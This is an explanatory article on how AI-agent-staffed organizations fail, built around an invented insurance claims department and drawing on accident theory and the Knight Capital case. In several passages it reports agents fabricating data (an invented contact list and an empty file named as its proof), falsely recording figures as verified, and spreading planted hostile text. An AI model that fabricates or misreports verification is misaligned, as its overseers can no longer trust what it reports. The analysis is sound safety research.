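# How organizations staffed largely by AI agents fail

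## How a company staffed by AI agents works

An agent-staffed organization is a company or department in which AI agents hold many of the roles and mostly take their input from other agents. For example, one agent reads a customer's letter, another works out what the company owes, and a third sends the money. The agents run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few people set the goals and handle exceptions. Such an organization can fail even when each agent does roughly what it was told. Researchers trying to explain these failures draw on two older subjects, industrial accidents and the management of workers by software.

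### Agents, manager agents and handoffs

An AI agent is a language model that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, make this loop the test of whether something counts as an agent at all. With the loop, a model can try one approach, see it fail and try another. A fixed sequence of steps that calls a language model at two or three points can't do that, so it isn't an agent. (Words like "plan" describe the text a model produces. They imply nothing about a mind behind it.)

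The model only takes in text or images and produces text. Ordinary software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a database search or a bank transfer, and feeds the results back to the model. An agent's abilities therefore depend on its tools, which are the programs it can call, and its permissions, which determine the records it can access and how much money it can transfer. An agent without permission to make payments can't make one, even if someone sends it a persuasive email requesting it, but it may be able to ask another agent that has permission.

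An agent's working memory is its context window, the text the model reads before producing each step. Everything the model takes into account has to fit in it. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes how this works in the AI Village, a public experiment in which 27 agents share a digital workspace for eight hours a day. At the start of a session, each agent receives a prompt containing its name, its goal, recent messages and its own memory file. It then takes one action at a time. After 40 actions, it has to choose what to add to the memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it and continues from the shorter version. A longer context window only postpones the problem, since the agent still has to choose what it will need in its next session.

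When a job is too large or too varied for one agent, a manager agent divides it, assigns the parts to other agents and collects the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a hub with spokes, in which the manager agent holds the whole task and the others generally see only their own part. If the manager agent divides the work badly, the mistake affects every agent below it, and none of them can easily notice.

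A handoff occurs when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The output can be a paragraph, a completed form or a file in a shared folder, and the format affects how easily missing information is noticed. Reid and colleagues give the example of an insurance claim. If the claim is passed on as a form with fields for the policy number, incident date and amount, an empty field is obvious, and the receiving agent can stop and ask about it. If it is passed on as a sentence that mentions only the amount and the policy, nobody notices that the date is missing, and the receiving agent tends to assume whatever is usually true.

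### An invented claims department

Suppose a home insurer handles about 600 claims a day with six AI agents and one human supervisor. All six agents run on the same language model. Each agent's role, such as assessor or fraud checker, comes from a page of instructions and a set of tools and permissions.

| Agent | What it receives | What it may do | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | New claim records and the other agents' results | Assign work, send it back, close a claim, alert the supervisor | Tasks for the other agents |
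| Intake | The customer's messages, photographs and invoices | Write to the customer, create a claim record | A form and a two-sentence summary |
| Assessment | The form and the summary | Look up policy terms and repair prices | A decision on cover and an amount |
| Fraud-check | The form and the proposed amount | Search past claims | A risk score with a reason |
| Payment | The amount and the bank details | Prepare a transfer, and release it after approval | A prepared transfer, later a receipt |
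| Review | The form, the summary and the other agents' entries | Approve the payment or return the claim | An approval or a list of faults |

On Monday, March 9, a customer writes that she has found water under her kitchen sink and that the floor is ruined. She attaches four photographs and a $6,200 repair quote. The intake agent asks for her policy number, fills in the form, writes its two sentences and passes both to the manager agent, which opens a task for the assessment agent. That agent finds that the policy covers leaking pipes, compares the quote with a price list, subtracts a $500 deductible and proposes $5,700. The manager agent sends the claim to the fraud-check agent, which finds no earlier claims and returns a low score. The payment agent then prepares a transfer. The review agent checks that every entry is present and that the transfer matches the assessment, then approves it.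 The payment agent releases the money.

The whole process takes eleven minutes, mostly spent waiting for the customer to find her policy number. Because everything passes through the manager agent, the claim goes through ten handoffs, and no agent after the first handoff reads the customer's own words.

The supervisor has seen none of it either. She has told the manager agent to send her any claim above $10,000, any claim with a high fraud score, and any claim the review agent has returned twice. On an ordinary day, that is about 25 of the 600 claims. For the rest, she relies on a weekly report that the manager agent writes.

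### How agents resemble human staff, and where the likeness ends

An insurer staffed by AI agents is organized much like an ordinary insurance office. The agents have job descriptions and a reporting line, and each works from partial information. For example, the agent that assesses claims has the policy terms but has never dealt with the customer. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers should learn from organization science because of such similarities. Firms have long had to weigh the benefits of specialists against the difficulty of coordinating them, and designers of agent teams must do the same. Insurers can also apply some of the safeguards they use with clerks almost unchanged, by giving each agent only the permissions it needs, recording every action, and ensuring that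 no agent both starts and approves a payment.

The comparison is weaker for motives. Management sets an employee's goals, and a contract supplies part of the incentive to meet them. According to Xian and colleagues, the user or the provider sets an agent's goal, and a reward function (the score that training or deployment steers the system toward) takes the place of the contract. A human assessor who approves bad claims may lose a bonus or a job, and will probably remember the episode. An agent has no career or reputation at stake and may exist only for the length of a task, so the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not make it careful, and someone else has to answer for what it did.

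The most obvious difference is speed. The agents settle a claim in minutes, but the supervisor reads no faster than before, so a fault can spread through the whole department before she opens the first file.

Agents can also be copied, which is less familiar. If a storm brings in 5,000 claims overnight, the insurer can start forty more assessment agents within minutes, without hiring or training anyone. These copies will tend to misread an ambiguous policy clause in the same way, whereas forty new human assessors would misread it in several different ways and their disagreements would reveal the problem. The copies won't match exactly, because a language model's output is partly random, but they share any flaws in the model or the instructions. The same problem arises when one model fills several roles. The review agent and the assessment agent have different titles and seem independent,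 but if one misreads a document, the other may well misread it too.

Both people and AI agents forget, but an experienced clerk usually knows which decisions were shaky. Kozobarich distinguishes two kinds of memory loss among the agents of the AI Village. Sometimes an agent forgets and repeats work, which is wasteful but fairly harmless. Sometimes it inherits a note saying that it has already checked something, but the doubts it had at the time were lost when the note was summarized. The second kind is harder to catch because the note looks reliable. Keeping more records doesn't solve the problem by itself. The Village's agents write onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, but they don't return to them, so they learn the same lessons again. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) describes a trial shop in San Francisco where an AI agent managed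 human workers. Because the staff handbook had "disappeared" from its working memory, the agent was slow to deal with a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts.

### How far such organizations exist in late 2026

Most companies that use AI agents are not agent-staffed organizations, because an employee gives an agent a task, reads the result and decides what to do with it. In the claims department above, the agents' work mostly goes to other agents, and a person sees only what the rules send her. Surveys seldom distinguish between these arrangements, so any estimate of how common agent-staffed organizations are has to combine partial evidence from other sources.

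*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest figures, drawn from about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 into early 2026. About 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Of those, 66% used it solely to help with tasks. Among firms that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. The share of firms reporting AI-related job decreases was 2%. Only around a tenth of the businesses approached responded, and the answers are most of a year old, which is a long time in this field. Still, the figures would have to be enormously wrong for the economy to consist largely of companies staffed by AI.

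Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that deployment of agents in 2025 was in single digits across nearly all business functions. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of surveyed organizations with revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier, while smaller organizations stayed at about 22%. An organization can meet that description with a single customer-service agent, so the figure is weak evidence of agents working with one another.

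The evidence on that narrower question seems to conflict. Databricks' *State of AI Agents 2026* (2026), from a company that sells tools for building agents, reported that use of multi-agent systems had grown by 327% in four months. Growth of that size is easy to reach from a small base, and Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), from a firm of industry analysts, suggests that the base is small. Three-quarters of business leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority had them doing meaningful work beyond something like a chatbot, and large multi-agent systems were rarer still. Reid and colleagues heard much the same in mid-2026 from insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, few of which were deliberately connecting agents to one another. The main exception was programming, where commercial tools already start several worker agents at once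 to handle parts of a task. Where customer-facing systems did pass a query from one agent to another, usually only one agent was active at a time and it received the original request in full. The invented insurer, with its two-sentence summaries, is somewhat ahead of that practice and less cautious.

AI laboratories are further along. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining the effect on research there. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the speedup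 range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't easily narrow the range. Neither the share of code nor the speedup shows that Anthropic is an agent-staffed organization, because neither measures who chose the work or who approved it.

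Some small, experimental firms are run mainly by agents, or soon will be. *Small Business Owners Are Replacing Entire Teams With AI* (Hill, 2026) describes founders who manage whole teams of agents. For *Paperclip AI Review 2026*, Ganglani (2026) spent a weekend using a free program that gives agents an organization chart, budgets and points where work waits for approval, and concluded that a "zero-human" company still needs a human. The startup Skyfall AI planned to buy an existing company and give an AI real authority over it, aiming to double the company's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). These cases don't show how many such firms there are, but the surveys make it unlikely that they are common.

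### Mistakes by one agent and failures between agents

Accident researchers, including the sociologist Charles Perrow, have argued since the 1980s that serious failures often arise from how an organization is arranged: which parts depend on which, who can see what, and how much time anyone has to step in. An organization can fail even when every part works as specified, though people tend to look for a broken part or a careless operator after a disaster. Reid and colleagues (2025) write that, similarly, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found experimental support for this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, where they gave the same 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. On average, the teams did better on the business goals but kept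 less closely to the standards of conduct being tested. Because the model was the same, the difference had to come from how the agents were arranged.

The claims department can fail in either way. If the intake agent misreads a $650 invoice as $6,500, the failure is a single agent's mistake. An investigator can find the agent and the line where it went wrong, and testing the intake agent alone on enough invoices would probably have exposed the weakness.

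Suppose the policy of the customer with the ruined floor began on March 1, and her message also mentioned that the floor had felt soft since January. The intake agent is instructed to enter the date the customer gives for the incident, so it enters March 9, the day she found the water. The two-sentence summary describes the leak and leaves out the soft floor for lack of space. The assessment agent is instructed to check that the incident falls within the period of cover, and March 9 does. The fraud-check agent looks for earlier claims and finds none, since she is a new customer. The review agent confirms that the form is complete and the amounts agree. The insurer then pays $5,700 for damage that began before her policy started.

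It is hard to say which agent made the mistake. The intake agent used the date field for the day of discovery, and the assessment agent read it as the day the damage began. Either reading is reasonable, and each agent would pass a test of its own job, so the failure lies in the handoff between them. A more capable intake agent might still have mentioned the soft floor, so the two kinds of failure aren't completely separate, and many real cases mix them. The misread invoice, for example, begins as a single agent's error, but the assessment agent receives the $6,500 figure as fact, and the sum is too small to reach the supervisor.

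## Why small faults spread quickly through tightly linked agents

The insurer paid $5,700 once for the ruined floor, but the same misunderstanding between two agents could recur in hundreds of claims. A fault in one part of the department could also set off faults in others. When a failure spreads through an organization this way, it is called a cascade. Researchers have long asked why some organizations suffer cascades while others absorb similar faults, and most answers still start from Charles Perrow's work.

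Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that adding warnings and safeguards, engineers' usual response to an accident, fails in certain systems because each precaution adds complexity and may make new kinds of accident possible. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail sometimes, so people add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with most failures. Occasionally, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way nobody anticipated, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. Whether this ends in disaster depends on two properties of the system.

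Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can interact in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Its opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so trouble in the first can show up somewhere that seems unrelated. Feedback loops, parts that serve several functions, and instruments that give only indirect information add to interactive complexity.

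A system is tightly coupled when there is so little slack between its parts that a fault in one soon affects the next. Its steps can't be delayed, their order is fixed, and there is only one way to reach the goal. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step, change the order or improvise a substitute.

The two properties vary separately, so there are four combinations. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so engineers can understand the failure of a component but can't isolate it from the rest. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Its failures can interact in ways the operators can't work out, and can spread before they have time to try. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because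 they follow from how the system is arranged, even though they may be very rare.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their water. *Organizational Risks*, a 2023 essay on AI accidents, recounts that a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have alerted the operators. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it but stuck open. A misleading indicator led the operators to think the valve had closed while cooling water kept escaping.

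The operators now had contradictory readings. Pressure was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, but falling in the core. They had learned to avoid overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which was the worst thing they could have done. More than half the core melted, and the rest might have too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't worked out what was wrong. Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

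Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes a warning 18 months before the accident, when a relief valve of the same kind failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators also cut back the cooling. That plant was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer proposed warning other plants. His memo passed between departments for months, until a manager remarked at the water cooler that there was "no problem", without making clear which problem he meant. Perrow doesn't blame negligence, because plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year and the important ones could be identified only in hindsight.

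*Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) weighs Perrow's technological explanation against an alternative. The memo complicates Perrow's explanation because a letter to the other plants might have prevented the accident. But it also illustrates Perrow's own point that loose coupling between companies slows warnings as well as faults.

Perrow had another reason to think some accidents unavoidable. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because responses must be fast and only those at the top see the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs local control too, because only the people near the equipment can make sense of small, odd failures. It is hard, perhaps impossible, for one organization to have both. Where an accident could kill hundreds of people, Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the system. The claims department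 has a mild version of this dilemma, because the manager agent follows every claim but works from forms and summaries, while the intake agent reads the customer's own words but can't stop a payment.

### Organizations that rarely fail

Some organizations do hazardous work for decades with very few accidents, which is hard to reconcile with Perrow's pessimism. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, soon joined by Karl Weick, began studying what they came to call high-reliability organizations. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they started with the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

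The study found habits that partly resolve the dilemma of central versus local control. Decisions follow the hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency whoever has the relevant expertise decides, regardless of rank. Staff train continually, and managers leave operating decisions to those nearest the work, stepping in only when something is about to go wrong. On a carrier, a second crew member watches many tasks, and important messages travel by several routes. The carriers studied had 20 different communication devices.

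In reply, Perrow points to Scott Sagan, who used both theories to examine accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Sagan also argued that backups can do more harm than good. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that Sagan's near misses can be read as evidence of either luck or strong defenses.

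Their stronger objection to the high-reliability research is that its usual examples had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, their staff understood it almost completely, and in peacetime safety rarely conflicted with their other goals. Air traffic control is also much less tightly coupled than it looks. Its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handoffs between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Roberts concedes that most of the researchers chose organizations that already seemed reliable and then looked for the reasons. Without similar organizations that failed for comparison, it is hard to know which habits made the difference.

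One lesson from the carriers transfers fairly well. Even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing, and Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because calling off a landing almost always leads to a safe state. At a busy airport, the same decision can put an aircraft in the path of another that is taking off. The insurer could let any of its six agents hold a single payment, since doing so is usually safe. Holding 5,000 payments after a storm would be less safe, because some customers may have nowhere to sleep.

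### Where the claims department falls

The department is tightly coupled. A claim takes eleven minutes, the steps have a fixed order, and no one else is ready to take over if an agent stops. Its complexity is harder to judge. A claim moves through the agents in a nearly straight line, but the review agent can send it back, all six agents run on one model, and most of them get their information about the customer only from a form and a summary.

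Two rules that look harmless could combine to pay a customer twice. The payment agent must report a transfer as failed if the bank sends no receipt within five minutes, and the manager agent must reassign any failed task. One afternoon, the bank's receipts arrive ten minutes late, though the transfers themselves go through. The manager agent assigns each payment again. The review agent sees that the amount of the new transfer matches the assessment and approves it, so the customer receives the money twice. No agent has broken a rule, and someone testing the department on a day when the receipts arrived on time would have found nothing wrong.

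Leveson and colleagues criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers for assuming that accidents require a part to fail. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although every part worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have saved it. When the legs unfolded, they produced a brief false signal, as the engineers knew they would. The landing software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending.

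They also doubt that anyone can place a whole industry on Perrow's chart. His definitions are vague, and he gives every plant in an industry the same position although their designs differ. His placements also don't match the accident record very well. He puts commercial aircraft in the dangerous corner, but they rarely crash, while mining and oil refining, which he rated as less prone to system accidents, have killed many people. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from its accidents, which would make the argument circular. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, also calls the concepts ill-defined and adds that the theory covers very few accidents and is of little use for policy.

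Perrow partly answers his critics. He never expected most accidents to be normal ones, and he cites Wolf and Berniker (1999), who measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and found support for the theory. But the critics are right about the vagueness, and their remedy of classifying particular designs by their actual links is a good one for agents too. It makes more sense to ask what a given change would do to a particular department than to call "AI agents" tightly coupled in general.

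| Change | Effect on coupling | Effect on complexity | Main gain or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold approved payments until the next morning | Looser, since staff can still cancel | Almost none | Customers wait up to a day |
| Give the assessment agent the customer's original message | Almost none | Lower, since its information is direct | More text to process for each claim |
| Split claims among regional teams with separate databases and credentials | Looser, since a fault tends to stay in one region | Lower within each team | More upkeep, and fraud across regions is harder to find |
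| Let the manager agent repeat failed transfers | Tighter | Higher, because of the new feedback loop | Less work for the supervisor |
| Add a second review agent | Slightly tighter if every claim must pass it | Higher | May catch some errors |

Splitting the department into regional teams is close to the solution Perrow (2012) favors in *Getting to Catastrophe*. A designer who expects some parts to fail can group them into modules, so that a failure in one doesn't bring down the rest. Engineers can also test each module separately. Modular systems are usually somewhat less efficient, which is why companies link parts together in the first place.

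### What couples agents to one another

Automatic handoffs remove the delays between steps that give people time to catch mistakes, which most offices never planned. In a human claims office, a file might sit in a tray until after lunch, and in that time a customer might call or a colleague might spot a mistake. When one agent's output immediately starts another agent's task, that delay disappears. Making the agents faster shortens any gaps that remain elsewhere in the process.

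A shared database connects agents that never exchange a message. If the intake agent enters the wrong policy number, the fraud-check agent may later find that claim under another customer's name and raise that customer's risk score. Reid and colleagues give a real example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a workspace. In mid-2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file named as if it held the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, though people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. A company's shared drive could spread a mistake in the same way, although the Village isn't a company and the only harm there was wasted time.

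Shared credentials also link agents, though less visibly. Suppose all six agents log in to the claims system through one account. If one agent repeatedly enters a wrong password, the system may lock the account and stop all six. If an agent starts damaging records, the supervisor can't block it without blocking the others, so she may hesitate. The log will also show only that the account made the changes, which slows the search for the agent responsible. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent have its own identity, linked to a named person who answers for it.

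Depending on a single model supplier creates a similar link. If the supplier's service goes down, all six agents stop at once, including the manager agent that would otherwise rearrange the work. If the supplier updates the model, all six may start behaving differently at the same time. The insurer could keep a second supplier in reserve, but instructions written for one model may not work well with another, so it would have to test the replacement regularly.

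Finally, there may be no pause between decision and action. The payment agent releases money as soon as the review agent approves it. Anyone can correct a mistaken decision in the record before the money goes out, but afterward the insurer has to ask a customer to return it. Even an hour's delay wouldn't improve the decisions, but it would give someone a chance to catch a bad one.

### How quickly the loss grows

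A rough estimate shows why speed matters so much:

loss = actions per hour × harm per action × hours until stopped

Suppose a database update deletes the deductible from one common type of policy. The assessment agent treats the blank as zero, so each affected customer receives $500 too much. The review agent finds that the transfer matches the assessment. The amounts are too small to trigger the supervisor's $10,000 rule, and nothing suggests fraud. If the department handles its 600 claims over an eight-hour day, it processes 75 an hour, and slightly more than half of them might involve this type of policy.

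With 40 wrong payments an hour at $500 each, the insurer loses $20,000 an hour. The same fault costs $10,000 if someone stops the payments after half an hour, $120,000 after six hours, and $800,000 if nobody notices until the weekly report, 40 working hours later.

A human assessor could make the same mistake, but would settle far fewer claims in six hours. An assessor who had subtracted a deductible from every claim for years would also probably ask why it was missing. Extra copies of an agent increase the loss in proportion to the claims they handle. Stopping the failure also takes time, because someone has to notice the problem, find its source and have the authority to halt it. A circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts activity when a set limit is crossed, can shorten that time.

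The estimate assumes a steady rate and equal harm from each action. A cascade that draws in more agents will grow faster than estimated, and the insurer may recover some of the overpayments. The formula doesn't fit harms such as the release of a customer's medical records, where the first disclosure may cause most of the harm.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

One example comes from an older form of automation that involved no language model. On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of faulty trading software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

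Knight used a program that split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told this function when an order was complete, and didn't test the function again. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on its servers that reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

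When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked properly. On the eighth server, the setting activated the old function, which kept sending small orders because it could no longer register that a customer's order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the completed orders, but that information never reached the program sending the small orders. In 45 minutes, Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 customer orders. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it hadn't meant to sell.

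Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error connected with the old function. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those as well.

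For 45 minutes, Knight made about 5.3 million trades an hour and lost an average of roughly $115 on each. If the loss had grown evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. That figure is only a guide, because the actual loss depended on price movements and the cost of getting rid of the shares. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, which was small compared with the trading loss.

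At Knight, several minor faults combined, and tight coupling made them disastrous, though none would have been alone. The failure doesn't meet Perrow's definition of a normal accident, although it resembles one. Perrow writes that a normal accident happens although "everyone tries very hard to play safe", and he excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima for that reason. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's losses. Tight coupling can therefore be ruinous even when the original fault is ordinary and avoidable.

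### What each side predicts for agents

On Perrow's account, even a careful company with fast, closely connected agents will occasionally suffer accidents that nobody foresaw. Adding agents to check the work will prevent some failures and contribute to others. But Perrow also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers failed because of how they stored dates, yet the failures stayed isolated. Similarly, a cascade of agent failures might wreck one insurer's claims department without reaching its competitors, unless they share a supplier.

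High-reliability research suggests that good habits can keep such accidents rare. The insurer would investigate near misses, train its staff for emergencies, and let the person who understands a problem override the usual chain of command. But researchers found these habits in organizations with stable, well-understood technology, which an insurer that replaces its model every few months doesn't have. The AI Village's agents also write down lessons without returning to them, so for now the theory gives more reason to be confident in the people around the agents than in the agents themselves.

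If Hopkins is right, most failures will be more mundane, with causes that a competent manager could have found beforehand, as at Knight. Leveson and colleagues would not make a single prediction for all agent-staffed companies, because they think the risk depends on each company's design. Two insurers could run the same six agents and have very different failure records because only one holds its payments overnight.

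## How errors pass from one agent to the next unnoticed

Holding payments overnight helps an insurer only if someone notices the error before morning, and often nothing draws attention to it. A program that crashes usually produces an error message, but an agent that receives a wrong figure tends to produce a complete, tidy result from it. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal. Reid and colleagues point out that programming is a partial exception, because engineers can run the code and faults tend to surface quickly. Insurers get no such feedback on an overpaid claim, since few customers report being paid too much.

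### How a guess becomes a recorded fact

Suppose a pipe bursts behind a customer's washing machine. He tells the insurer that he has no quote yet, but his neighbor paid "maybe $4,800" for something similar. The repair will cost $1,900.

The intake agent's form requires a repair cost but has no field for its source, so the agent enters 4,800. Its summary mentions a burst pipe and a repair cost of $4,800, but not the neighbor. The assessment agent finds the number where a plumber's quote normally goes. Its price list gives a range of $1,500 to $6,000 for burst pipes, so the figure looks ordinary, and the agent subtracts the $500 deductible and proposes $4,300. The fraud-check agent finds no earlier claims and returns a low score, which later readers may take as support for the amount, though the agent never examined it. Finally, the review agent confirms that the form, the summary and the assessment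 agree, which they do because all three are based on one sentence in the customer's message.

The insurer overpays by $2,900, and the mistake may affect later claims. If the insurer updates its price list from paid claims, the neighbor's guess becomes part of the evidence for what burst pipes cost.

Only the intake agent saw the word "maybe". The others could have asked where the figure came from, but if each agent rechecked everything it received, it would redo the whole job, and the insurer would gain little from having six agents.

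*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in simulated companies, distinguishes repeating an error from changing its status. If one agent invents a figure and the next repeats it with its source and any stated doubts intact, only the first agent has failed. The handoff contributes to the failure when a form lists the figure as verified, a summary drops its source, or an approval relies on it. Ma and colleagues found a programming case of this kind in logs from other researchers' experiments. An agent couldn't yet run a test because a library wasn't installed, so it passed on the output it predicted. The planning agent treated the prediction as a real test result and declared the fix verified.

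Agents can also pass on a false claim that a figure has been verified. Failure-First's *verification hallucination in multi agent systems*, a small research project's account of its own mistake, describes a file that listed 17,311 graded results as a verified figure, when the database held 10,944. Agents had copied the number from earlier agents and written as if they had checked it.

### The arithmetic of a chain

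Even very reliable steps add up to a fairly unreliable process. Suppose a claim passes through ten steps, each of which gives a correct result 98% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the claim. The chance that all ten steps are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of claims come out wrong. At 600 claims a day, that is about 110. Now suppose the insurer adds a check after every step that catches and corrects 60% of new errors. The error rate at each step falls from 2% to 0.8%, and

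0.992¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

which leaves about 46 wrong claims a day.

Both results assume that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice, errors probably cluster in the difficult claims. Clustering makes the chain more accurate than calculated, because several errors in one claim spoil only that claim. In the extreme case where all ten steps fail on the same 2% of claims, 98% come out right. But clustering also makes the check less effective, because the checker may miss errors in the same claims that the agents get wrong, especially if it runs on a similar model.

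The calculation also assumes that the check never damages correct work. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) reports tests of three-agent teams in which a planner proposes an approach, an executor carries it out and a critic reviews the result. The tests measured how often an agent corrected a wrong answer it had received and how often it damaged a right one. Models performed differently depending on their role. Some planned consistently, for example, while critics' results varied a lot. Structured handoffs markedly improved accuracy, and teams that mixed different models were often the most efficient.

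When most work is correct, a checker has far more chances to spoil something than to fix it, so even a low harm rate matters. If the check in the ten-step example still catches 60% of errors but also turns 1% of correct outputs into wrong ones, the share of correct claims drops from 92% to about 84%, barely better than with no check. If the harm rate goes above roughly 1.2%, the insurer would do better without the check. A reviewer that can only return a claim with questions is safer in this respect than one that rewrites it, although returning good claims takes time.

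### When one error produces several more

A chain has only one path for an error to follow. In a shared workspace, several agents may read the same output, and each may repeat the error in work that others then read. The calculation resembles the one epidemiologists use for infections:

new errors per error = number of readers × chance that each passes it on

If four agents read each output and each passes an error on with probability 0.3, one error produces 1.2 more on average. The number of new errors grows by a fifth each round, so after ten rounds one original error has led to about 32 wrong outputs, counting itself. If the probability is 0.15, each error produces only 0.6 more, and the expected total is 2.5. Errors die out if this average stays below 1. The insurer could get it below 1 by making agents more skeptical or by letting fewer of them read each output, since two readers at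 0.3 also produce an average of 0.6.

These are averages, so even at 1.2, about 60% of errors die out by chance, usually within the first few rounds. The rest account for the growth. An insurer could therefore run the same system for weeks, see every small error disappear, and wrongly conclude that errors don't spread.

The estimate assumes that readers pass on errors independently and with equal probability, and that there are always new agents to reach. A department of six soon runs out of new agents, so the formula fits large workspaces better. Independence is also doubtful. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of a team's first agent and tracked what share of the agents adopted it. In chains, the share rose one step at a time. When an agent heard the error from several others, the mentions reinforced one another, which makes the error more likely to spread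 than the formula implies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which deliberately hostile text, placed in shared files, reached 60–80% of agents over up to eight handoffs.

### Which failures researchers have recorded

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalog of failures in agent teams. It draws on 1,642 traces, or complete logs of a team's work, from seven programs for running agent teams. Human experts read 150 of the traces closely and identified 14 types of failure. Their labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labeled the full collection, and its agreement with the experts was somewhat lower, at 0.77.

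| Category | Failure type | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
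| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| Checking (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
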